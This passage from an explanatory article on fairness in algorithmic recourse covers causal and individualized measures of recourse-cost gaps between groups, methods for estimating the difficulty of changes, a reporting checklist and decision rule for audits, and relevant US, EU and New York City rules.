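| Group A | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Group B | $12,000 | $12,000 |

In group A, a $6,000 raise adds 6 points directly and another 6 through $3,000 in extra savings. An audit that ignores the raise's effect on savings finds no gap.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues define unfairness at two levels. If $r_i$ is the minimum cost of an intervention that gets person $i$ accepted, and $r_i^{(a)}$ is what that cost would have been had the person belonged to group $a$, then

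$$\Delta_{\text{group}} = \max_{a,a'} \left|\bar r_a - \bar r_{a'}\right|, \qquad \Delta_{\text{individual}} = \max_{i,a} \left|r_i - r_i^{(a)}\right|.$$

One measure compares the average cost of recourse for rejected members of each group. Another compares each person with a counterpart who has the same background terms but belongs to another group. In one example, an applicant and the counterpart both earn $40,000 and have identical records, but their recourse costs differ by $6,000.

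Equal group averages do not guarantee fairness to individuals. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove this with a model in which the same background factor helps members of one group and hurts members of the other. Both groups have the same acceptance rate and costs, but everyone would have received the opposite decision if they had belonged to the other group.

They also prove that *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group, does not guarantee equal distances or either kind of causal fairness. In their credit card example, switching groups never moves anyone across the approval threshold. But a rejected person who is 1 unit short of the threshold in the group with the narrower spread of incomes would be 2 units short in the other group.

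Reducing the distance gap between groups also does not reliably reduce the causal gap. In one simulation, Gupta and colleagues' training method reduced the distance gap from 1.18 to 0.26 and the causal group gap from 0.44 to 0.12, but accuracy fell from 89.5% to 66.8%, a much larger loss than they found in their own tests. In another simulation, with nonlinear relationships, the method increased the distance gap from 0.04 to 0.37, while the causal gap stayed close to zero. These gaps are based on 50 rejected people per group, so the smaller differences may be noise.

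### The Adult data and the unknown causal model

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also audited a model of the Adult income data that did not use sex, age or nationality. They examined ten people with unfavorable predictions from each of eight groups. The widest gap in distance was between older US men and older non-US women, while the widest gap in causal cost, 33.32, was between older US women and older non-US women.

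The largest individual difference involved an older non-US woman who worked 25 hours a week. Her lowest-cost recourse was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67. Her counterpart, an older US man, needed a professional degree, at a cost of 5.5. The cost function assigns the same cost to one more weekly working hour as to one more level of education, so the degree appears 12 times easier than the longer hours. Using a causal model therefore does not correct a badly chosen cost function. More realistic costs could shrink or reverse the gaps.

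The main objection to causal audits is that auditors rarely know the causal model. For the Adult data, the researchers took a diagram of which features influence which from earlier work, but it doesn't show how strong the influences are. Estimating their strength requires further assumptions, for example that no hidden factor affects several features at once. Claims about counterparts are even harder to check, because nobody can observe the same person as a member of both groups. The result may depend heavily on these assumptions. For example, if members of group B saved a quarter of each raise instead of none, the applicant's counterpart would need $8,000, and the gap would fall from $6,000 to $2,000.

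A lender that knows only the causal diagram can guarantee individual fairness by restricting its model to features that group membership does not influence. In one simulation, this restriction reduced a logistic regression model's accuracy from 86.7% to 65.3%. The guarantee also assumes that people would have had the same permitted actions, at the same costs, in another group. As von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge, that assumption fails if law or social pressure keeps a group out of certain jobs.

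### Limits that differ from person to person

In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) tested what an audit can miss if it assumes that everyone can change the same features. They used simulated loan applications modeled on the German credit data. In the main scenarios, each applicant could change only two of four potentially changeable features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration.

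The researchers gave each person one of two profiles. Two-thirds of people with the *privileged* profile could change income and savings, and two-thirds of those with the other profile could change loan amount and duration. Everyone else could change one feature from each pair. The researchers also assigned race at random, so it had no effect on any other feature.

| Scenario | Who has the privileged profile | Recourse costs |
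|---|---|---|
| No personal limits | Not applicable | Higher for women than for men |
| Random limits | People chosen at random | Wider gap between women and men |
| Limits linked to income | The top 25% of earners | Even wider gap between women and men |
| Limits linked to race | 90% of white people and 5% of non-white people | New gap by race, with non-white women worst off |

Budde and colleagues chart these gaps but do not state their sizes. They do give figures for a related test in which each person could change only two features, chosen at random. An exhaustive search using the true causal model found realistic recourse for 54% of people, compared with 96% when everyone could change all four features. The mean cost was also higher, at 0.078 compared with 0.057, even though it excluded people for whom the search found no realistic recourse.

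The race gap arises partly because the researchers chose how strongly race would determine what people could change. The experiment shows that a universal list of actions can hide a gap, but it doesn't measure how large such gaps are among real borrowers. The researchers estimated the costs in the table with a neural network, so search error may account for part of the gaps.

The direction of the race gap also depends on the cost function. Budde and colleagues describe income and savings as harder to change than loan terms, but they weight all four features equally in their reported costs. The privileged profile probably has lower costs because, in the simulated data, higher income often raises savings too. If a raise counted as several times harder than a smaller loan, the gap could shrink or reverse.

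### Attempts to measure difficulty

Most people would struggle to say how many times harder it is to raise their income than to move house, but they can usually say which is harder. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, develop the method for turning such answers into costs that they had proposed for recourse summaries. It uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each feature $f$ an ease score $\beta_f$ and assumes that

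$$P(f \text{ is easier to change than } g) = \frac{e^{\beta_f}}{e^{\beta_f}+e^{\beta_g}}.$$

The cost of changing a feature is $-\beta_f$. If 75% of answers rate savings as easier to change than income, the two costs differ by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

Rawal and Lakkaraju show that ranking features by cost is not enough to determine which recourse option is easier. In their example, one option changes the loan amount and the applicant's age, and the other changes address and income. Two sets of costs rank these four features in the same order, but the first option has a 55% chance of being easier under one set and a 32% chance under the other.

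The estimated costs have two weaknesses for comparing groups. First, they reflect how consistently people agree that one change is harder than another, which may differ from how much harder it is. If everyone thought changing jobs was slightly harder than opening a bank account, the model would estimate an enormous difference in cost. Second, the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every feature's cost would leave the predicted answers unchanged, but it would add 2 to the cost of an action with two changes and 1 to the cost of an action with one. If men usually need one hard change and women need two easy ones, the arbitrary choice of zero could determine which group appears worse off.

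Rawal and Lakkaraju tested the method on simulated answers generated by the Bradley–Terry model. The test shows that the calculation works if people answer as the model assumes, but it doesn't show whether they do. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) applies the same model to home equity loan data, also with invented comparisons.

Other methods learn each person's costs separately. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) asks each person a handful of questions, but notes that the field still lacks evaluations with real users. One difficulty is creating a realistic situation in which participants feel a machine has treated them unfairly. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) asks people to choose between pairs of complete recommendations. In a simulation where the true costs had a different mathematical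 form from the one it assumed, it still found lower-cost recourse than the 2022 method after five questions. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) reports a total error of about 0.03 in its estimates of difficulty, but the researchers could calculate this only because they already knew the true values.

The available survey evidence gives little support for using distance as a substitute for difficulty. In a pilot survey for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), participants chose between two changes in each of 20 scenarios. They picked the one with the lower *weighted proximity*, a distance that gives features different weights, only 36% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The same paper cites research by Tominaga and colleagues (2024) in which people's willingness to accept a recommendation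 did not correlate with its distance or the number of features it changed. But acceptance is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because people may reject an easy change that seems irrelevant or unpleasant.

Auditors could also observe what people do after a rejection. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the example of people who avoid recommendations to get more education but are willing to change jobs, which suggests that the cost function understates how hard it is to get more education. Such observations would be most useful for detecting recourse bias if auditors compared how long the same change takes in different groups.

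That kind of data is scarce. Bell, Fonseca and colleagues knew of no public dataset from a real recourse system when they wrote *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024). They add that even the standard example, a bank recommending specific changes, does not seem to exist outside the research literature. US lenders do give reasons for denying credit, but these can be as vague as having too many bank cards with high balances, without saying how many is too many.

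### How much effort a person may fairly be asked to make

Even a perfect measure of effort would not show how much effort a lender or school may fairly demand. One simple standard is that equal effort should bring equal rewards. *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* (2019) measures how far groups are from this standard by comparing the rewards they get for the same effort, or the effort they need for the same reward.

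*How Much Effort Is Enough?* (Bell, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) starts from *substantive equality of opportunity*, which holds that people's prospects should not depend on circumstances outside their control. The 2024 version follows John Roemer's proposal to compare people only with others in similar circumstances, because circumstances influence both where people start and how much effort they make.

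In their example, two students, Anne and Dawn, apply to a gifted program. To add illustrative numbers, suppose the cutoff is 80. Anne improves from 78 to 82 and gets in, while Dawn improves from 50 to 72 and does not. Under Roemer's approach, the school should compare Dawn's improvement with that of other students who started in similar circumstances.

Bell and colleagues simulated 20 rounds of competition for 100 places per round. Group membership made little difference to people's overall chances of selection, but many members of the disadvantaged group started with lower scores. The researchers then tried giving each group places in proportion to its size. The table compares the disadvantaged group with the advantaged one at the largest starting gap, where the lower-scoring members of the two groups were three standard deviations apart. It counts only people who succeeded after a rejection.

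| Expected effort of the disadvantaged group | Effort per success, open competition | Extra rounds needed | Effort per success, places divided | Extra rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 1.43 times | 2.53 | 0.98 times | −0.03 |
| The same | 1.64 times | 1.57 | 1.21 times | 0.04 |
| Twice as much | 1.61 times | −0.17 | 1.67 times | −0.05 |

In open competition, the disadvantaged group had to make about twice the effort to succeed as quickly as the other group. Dividing the places between the groups removed nearly all of the difference in time to success. But when the disadvantaged group already worked twice as hard, dividing the places slightly increased the difference in effort per success.

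The division also means sometimes choosing people with lower scores. Bell and colleagues did not measure the resulting loss, which in lending could mean more defaults. They also define effort as the improvement in a person's score, which assumes that a point is equally hard for everyone to gain. If points are harder to gain in the disadvantaged group, the table understates the difference in effort.

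They also tested Gupta and colleagues' method for equalizing distances. In one run, the decision boundary gradually reversed until people could improve their outcomes by making their features worse. Equalizing distances therefore does not ensure that the required changes are sensible.

### Three explanations of a cost gap

A cost gap that isn't due to search error can have one or more of three explanations. The model may require more of one group than the risk justifies, which is the clearest case of discrimination by the model. Rejected members of one group may be less qualified on average. Or inequality outside the model may make the same change harder for one group.

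*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) treats a cost gap between groups as a reason to investigate, since one group's rejected applicants may be farther from the decision boundary for reasons relevant to repayment. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) warns of a related mistake, which is to blame the recourse algorithm for the model's bias or the model for the recourse algorithm's bias.

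| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model demands too much of one group | At the same score, that group repays more often, and the cost gap remains among people with the same true risk |
| The groups differ in qualification | At the same score, both groups repay equally often, and the cost gap mostly disappears among people with the same true risk |
| The same change is harder for one group | That group needs more time or money to make the same change |

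Comparing people at equal risk, as Ustun and colleagues did with men and women, can help separate the first two explanations, but the result depends on how the auditor measures risk. Suppose a model unfairly subtracts 5 points from every member of group B. If the auditor matches people by the model's own score, the penalty disappears from the comparison, because each member of B is matched with a riskier member of A. Matching by true repayment risk would reveal the 5-point difference. But as with social burden, the auditor would need to know which rejected people would have repaid.

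Whether to adjust for differences between groups is also disputed. *Fairness through Equality of Effort* (2019), which compares how far a chosen variable must change for each group to reach the same outcome, warns that a simple comparison may be inappropriate if the groups differ in characteristics such as outstanding debt. *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler, 2022) extends this approach to changes in several variables, each with its own cost and limits. But if one group has more debt because of past discrimination, adjusting for debt removes part of the inequality the auditor may want to find. The adjustment is reasonable for judging the lender's model, but much less so for judging whether people have had equal opportunities.

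A lender's records alone usually aren't enough to separate differences in qualification from inequality in the world, because inequality can cause those differences. In the credit card example, finding out whether the spread of incomes reflects past discrimination would require evidence about wages and access to jobs.

The explanation also affects the remedy. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that in this example only a model that approved everyone or no one could equalize recourse. They instead simulate a subsidy of 1.5 units for everyone in the group with the wider income spread whose income is more than 1.5 units below the threshold. Under the assumed distributions, this would reduce the gap in mean cost from 0.80 to about 0.12. Every recipient would still be below the threshold but would need a smaller raise to qualify.

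## What a recourse audit should report

An auditor has to establish that a cost gap exists before trying to explain it. For example, an invented lender receives 2,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and accepts 60% of each. A permitted action moves a rejected person's income, savings or loan size by one or more whole bands, at a cost of 1 per band. The model is an ensemble of 100 trees, so an exact solver can find everyone's minimum recourse cost.

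### Results for each group

The table shows what the auditor should report for every group and why, with this lender's figures filled in.

| What to report | Reason | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number assessed (number rejected) | Small groups produce large gaps by chance | 2,000 (800) | 2,000 (800) |
| Acceptance rate | A group that faces more rejections needs recourse more often | 60% | 60% |
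| Share of rejected members with no recourse | The mean cost leaves them out | 5% | 5% |
| Number of people with a minimum cost of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Readers can work out any other summary from the full distribution | 240, 240, 160, 80, 40 | 80, 160, 200, 200, 120 |
| Median cost | A few extreme costs barely affect it | 2 | 3 |
| Mean cost among those with recourse | It reflects every cost, including the extreme ones | 2.26 | 3.16 |
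| Coverage at caps of 2, 3 and 5 | The worse-off group can change with the cap | 60%, 80%, 95% | 30%, 55%, 95% |
| Population-wide cost | It combines how often people need recourse with how hard it is | 1.06 | 1.40 |
| Social burden | It isolates the harm from mistaken rejections | Unknown | Unknown |

The two groups have equal acceptance rates, and equal coverage when the auditor sets no cap. An audit that reported only these two measures would show no difference, but rejected members of group B have to move 40% more bands on average than those of group A, and only half as many have recourse within two bands.

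The median treats people without recourse as having an infinite cost. The population-wide cost assigns them an arbitrary cost of 10, which doesn't affect the gap here because each group has 40 such people. Social burden is unknown, but the lender could estimate it by approving a small random sample of the people it would otherwise reject and seeing who repays, though some would default.

Group A's coverage is at least as high as group B's at every cap, so no choice of cap can make A look worse off. Group B would also keep the higher mean cost under any rescaling that kept the costs in the same order, such as squaring them to give long moves more weight. But giving changes in income more weight relative to changes in savings could reverse the result.

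### Information about the method

The figures mean little unless readers also know how the auditor got them. The report should state:

- the model version, approval threshold and population, because a stricter threshold can leave people without recourse;
- the permitted actions and their limits, because these determine who has no recourse;
- the cost function and any alternatives tried, because the direction of a gap can depend on them;
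- the search method and its settings, so that someone else can repeat the audit;
- a lower bound on costs, or a check against an exact solver, because found costs alone cannot prove which group is worse off;
- whether every group had the same search settings, because a longer search tends to find lower costs;
- a 95% confidence interval for each gap, because another sample of applicants would give a different figure;
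- the number of subgroups examined, because a long enough search will turn up some large gaps by chance.

### Repeating the audit with a second search

Suppose the auditor also compares applicants under 30 with older ones, and tries two ordinary searches before running the solver. The first recommends the nearest accepted record in the data, and the second changes each person's record in small steps. Both find an action for the same 1,520 people, so differences in coverage don't affect the comparison between the searches.

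| Method | Mean in A | Mean in B | Gap (B minus A) | Mean under 30 | Mean at 30 and over | Gap (younger minus older) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest record | 2.6 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Small steps | 2.4 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| Exact solver | 2.26 | 3.16 | 0.89 | 2.73 | 2.70 | 0.03 |

The finding that group B faces higher costs holds up in the second search, but the finding about younger applicants does not. The first search overstated younger applicants' costs because the lender had accepted few people under 30, so the nearest accepted record was often far away.

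The first search's gap of 0.5 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 0.7, which accounts for sampling error but not search error. A larger sample would therefore have made the auditor more confident in the wrong answer.

Finding the gap again in a second search does not prove that it is real either. Every permitted action costs at least 1, so without the solver the auditor would know only that the mean cost is between 1 and 2.4 in group A and between 1 and 3.3 in group B. The gap could then be anywhere from −1.4 to 2.3.

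### A decision rule

Before seeing any results, the auditor should choose the smallest gap that would matter, $\delta$. For this lender it might be a quarter of a band. If the mean minimum cost lies between $L_A$ and $U_A$ in group A and between $L_B$ and $U_B$ in group B, and $SE$ is the standard error of the gap, a rough range for the gap that allows for both kinds of error is

$$L_B - U_A - 1.96\,SE \quad \text{to} \quad U_B - L_A + 1.96\,SE.$$

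- *Gap found*: the whole range is above $\delta$, or the whole range is below $-\delta$.
- *No gap found*: the whole range is between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.
- *Undetermined*: anything else.

The auditor should repeat the test with every cost function named in advance, each with its own $\delta$, and report "undetermined" if the results disagree. A separate test should cover the share of people with no recourse.

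With the exact costs, the gap ranges from 0.77 to 1.01 between groups A and B, and from −0.12 to 0.18 between the two age groups. If the other cost functions agree, the auditor reports a gap between A and B and no gap by age. With only the two searches, both comparisons are undetermined.

An audit needs a lot of data to justify reporting "no gap found". With 50 people in each age range, the interval would extend about 0.5 either side of the estimate, so the audit could not show that the gap is within a quarter of a band, even if every cost were exact. Cavus and Yardimci's samples were no larger, so they would often be too small to rule out a gap of this size.

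### Correcting for many subgroups

FACTS found 12,880 subgroups in the Adult data. An auditor who tested that many at the usual 5% level should expect about 644 false alarms if no subgroup had a real gap.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. A subgroup's gap would then need a p-value below about 0.000004 to count as significant. To keep the same chance of detecting a real gap, the auditor would need almost four times as many people in each subgroup.

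This is stricter than necessary when subgroups overlap, because their results tend to rise and fall together. A *permutation test* accounts for the overlap. To compare women and men, the auditor shuffles the sex labels among the rejected people, repeats the entire subgroup search and records the largest ratio of a gap to its standard error. Doing this 1,000 times shows how large that ratio can get by chance. A subgroup counts as a finding only if its ratio in the real data exceeds the recorded ratio in at least 95% of the shuffles.

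A lender with plenty of data could instead search half of it for suspicious subgroups, then test only the ten most suspicious on the other half, using a significance threshold of 0.005 for each.

Some top-ranked subgroups would fail a significance test even without a correction for multiple comparisons. For the COMPAS subgroup in which the action worked for one of 14 white men and none of 31 Black men, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.31.

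### What the law requires

US rules on credit denials, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act and New York City's Local Law 144 all require some information about automated decisions, but none requires reporting recourse costs by group.

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a lender that rejects an application must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. In *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets this to mean that the lender must name the factors it actually scored but need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

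One method the CFPB accepts is to name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who just passed. The hypothetical applicant from earlier gets 40 points for her income and 8 for her savings. If people who just pass average 50 and 10, income is her largest shortfall and would come first in the notice. Yet to be approved, she would have to climb 46 percentiles in income or only 10 in savings. An accurate notice can therefore point someone toward the harder change. Ustun and colleagues propose adding a *flipset*, a list of specific changes that would each reverse the decision.

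Recent changes to Regulation B, which implements ECOA, make a cost gap less useful as legal evidence. In a final rule published in April 2026 and effective July 21, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB removed the "effects test" and declared that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability, as the CFPB (2026) explains in its examination procedures. *Disparate impact* means that a policy has discriminatory effects without a legitimate business justification, even if nobody intended them.

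A cost gap under a model that ignores sex is evidence of an effect, so it would not by itself support an ECOA claim under the new rule. A decision rule like the one in Black Box 1, which requires savings only from women, treats the sexes differently on its face, so a claim against it does not depend on the effects test.

The same amendments also restrict one possible remedy. According to the CFPB, lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a *special purpose credit program*, a lending program for a disadvantaged group. A lender that found higher recourse costs for women could not respond with such a program for women.

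Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Fair housing and fair lending organizations and two consultancies sued in Washington, DC, on May 27, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They argue that the CFPB exceeded its authority and skipped required procedures. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in Massachusetts on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. If either suit restores the effects test, evidence of unequal recourse costs could matter more.

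Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which include most systems used to credit-score individuals. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements (text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A lender could include a recourse action, but the article doesn't require one, and it covers individual decisions, not comparisons between groups.

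It is also unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. The AI Act's general start date was August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for this category of high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. The postponed chapter includes the rules that define a high-risk system, but not Article 86 itself. Systems in use by the new date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

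The postponed rules would require developers of high-risk systems to look for and correct bias. They do not prescribe a measure, so a developer could use recourse costs but would not have to.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. Under rules the city adopted in 2023, employers must publish a summary of an independent audit that includes *impact ratios*. Each ratio divides a group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If the invented lender were an employer with the same acceptance rates, both groups would have a ratio of 1.00, and the cost gap would not appear.

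### Software and systems in use

An auditor can already produce part of the reporting list with free software. The Python library humancompatible.explain includes an implementation of FACTS, but its default settings need attention:

- Any feature may change unless the user freezes it, so an action could involve becoming younger.
- Every feature has a cost weight of 1, and the code does not put numerical features on a common scale, so a change in dollars can swamp a change in years.
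- The search considers only combinations of features shared by at least 10% of people, compared with 1% in the Adult audit by Kavouras and colleagues, so it can miss small subgroups and unusual actions.
- The main scanning function uses equal effectiveness unless the user picks another measure, and that measure ignores cost.

The quick version of the audit returns only a description of the most biased subgroup and one score. For most measures, the score is the highest group result minus the lowest, so it doesn't show which group is worse off. Users can ask for a longer printed report with each group's result, the cost of each action and a chart of coverage against cost. They can also include the number of rejected people if they supply it.

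Neither version gives confidence intervals, a correction for the number of subgroups or a lower bound on costs. One measure, which compares the groups' whole cost curves, does account for group sizes.

An optional setting skips any subgroup where one of the compared groups has no available action. This removes the many infinite scores at the top of the FACTS rankings but also hides cases where, for example, men have recourse and women have none.

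Ustun and colleagues provide their exact method for linear models as open-source software, and an auditor can calculate most of the group figures from its results.

Ustun and colleagues intended their tools for people buying or assessing models as well as for developers. Like Cavus and Yardimci, however, they audited only models they had trained themselves. Lawless and colleagues studied Pennsylvania's sentencing instrument, which is closer to a system in use, but they did not measure recourse costs. Lenders may audit recourse privately, but none of the three laws would make them publish the results.

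### Objections to recourse audits

*Access to protected attributes* is a serious obstacle. US lenders generally may not ask applicants about race, color, religion, national origin or sex, although the FDIC, a bank regulator, lists self-tests among the exceptions. According to the CFPB, some lenders must record the ethnicity, race and sex of the main owners of businesses that apply for certain small-business loans. Those loans would therefore be easier to audit than credit cards.

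An auditor without this information might infer each person's group, for example from names and addresses. If a share $m_A$ of the people labeled A actually belong to B, a share $m_B$ of those labeled B belong to A, and these mistakes are unrelated to cost, then

$$\text{measured gap} = (1 - m_A - m_B) \times \text{true gap}.$$

With 15% of labels wrong in each group, the lender's measured gap would shrink from 0.89 to 0.63. The auditor would still find it, but might miss a smaller one. If the labeling mistakes are related to recourse cost, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

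The European Union now lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. Sex and age do not count as sensitive data, so comparing women with men does not require this permission. The conditions could make independent checks difficult, because other parties are not allowed to access the data and the company must delete it after correcting the bias. An outside auditor might have to give the company instructions and let it run the analysis.

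The objection that audits are too *expensive* is weaker for linear models and tree ensembles. At the speeds in published tests, finding exact costs for the lender's 1,600 rejected applicants would take less than three minutes for a linear model and about five hours for a tree ensemble. Deciding which actions to permit and what costs to assign them would probably take much longer. Ustun and colleagues suggest a quick first check of whether people can change every feature the model uses, whatever its current value. If they can, a linear model that accepts anyone at all gives everyone recourse, and the auditor can go straight to costs. Large neural networks are harder to audit, and even an expensive audit may end in "undetermined".

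An auditor can *game* the audit because it involves so many choices, including the cost cap that determined which group looked worse off in Black Box 1. Committing to these choices before seeing the results would prevent this, especially if a regulator or an independent auditor made them. A lender could also lower its reported costs by awarding points for something easy but irrelevant to repayment, such as an online quiz. Tracking whether people approved this way repay their loans would expose the problem.

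Applicants who learned exactly what the model rewards might also game it. This is mainly a reason for caution about individual advice, since an applicant can learn very little about how to get approved from a group's average recourse cost. Ustun and colleagues note that features people cannot change can make a model harder to manipulate.

*False precision* is the hardest objection to answer. The lender's mean costs of 2.26 and 3.16 are exact, but their calculation is based on the assumption that one band of income is as hard to gain as one band of savings, which may be inaccurate. The auditor can reduce the problem by describing changes in dollars or months and by testing other cost functions. Reporting only coverage would not help, since coverage treats every permitted change as equally hard.
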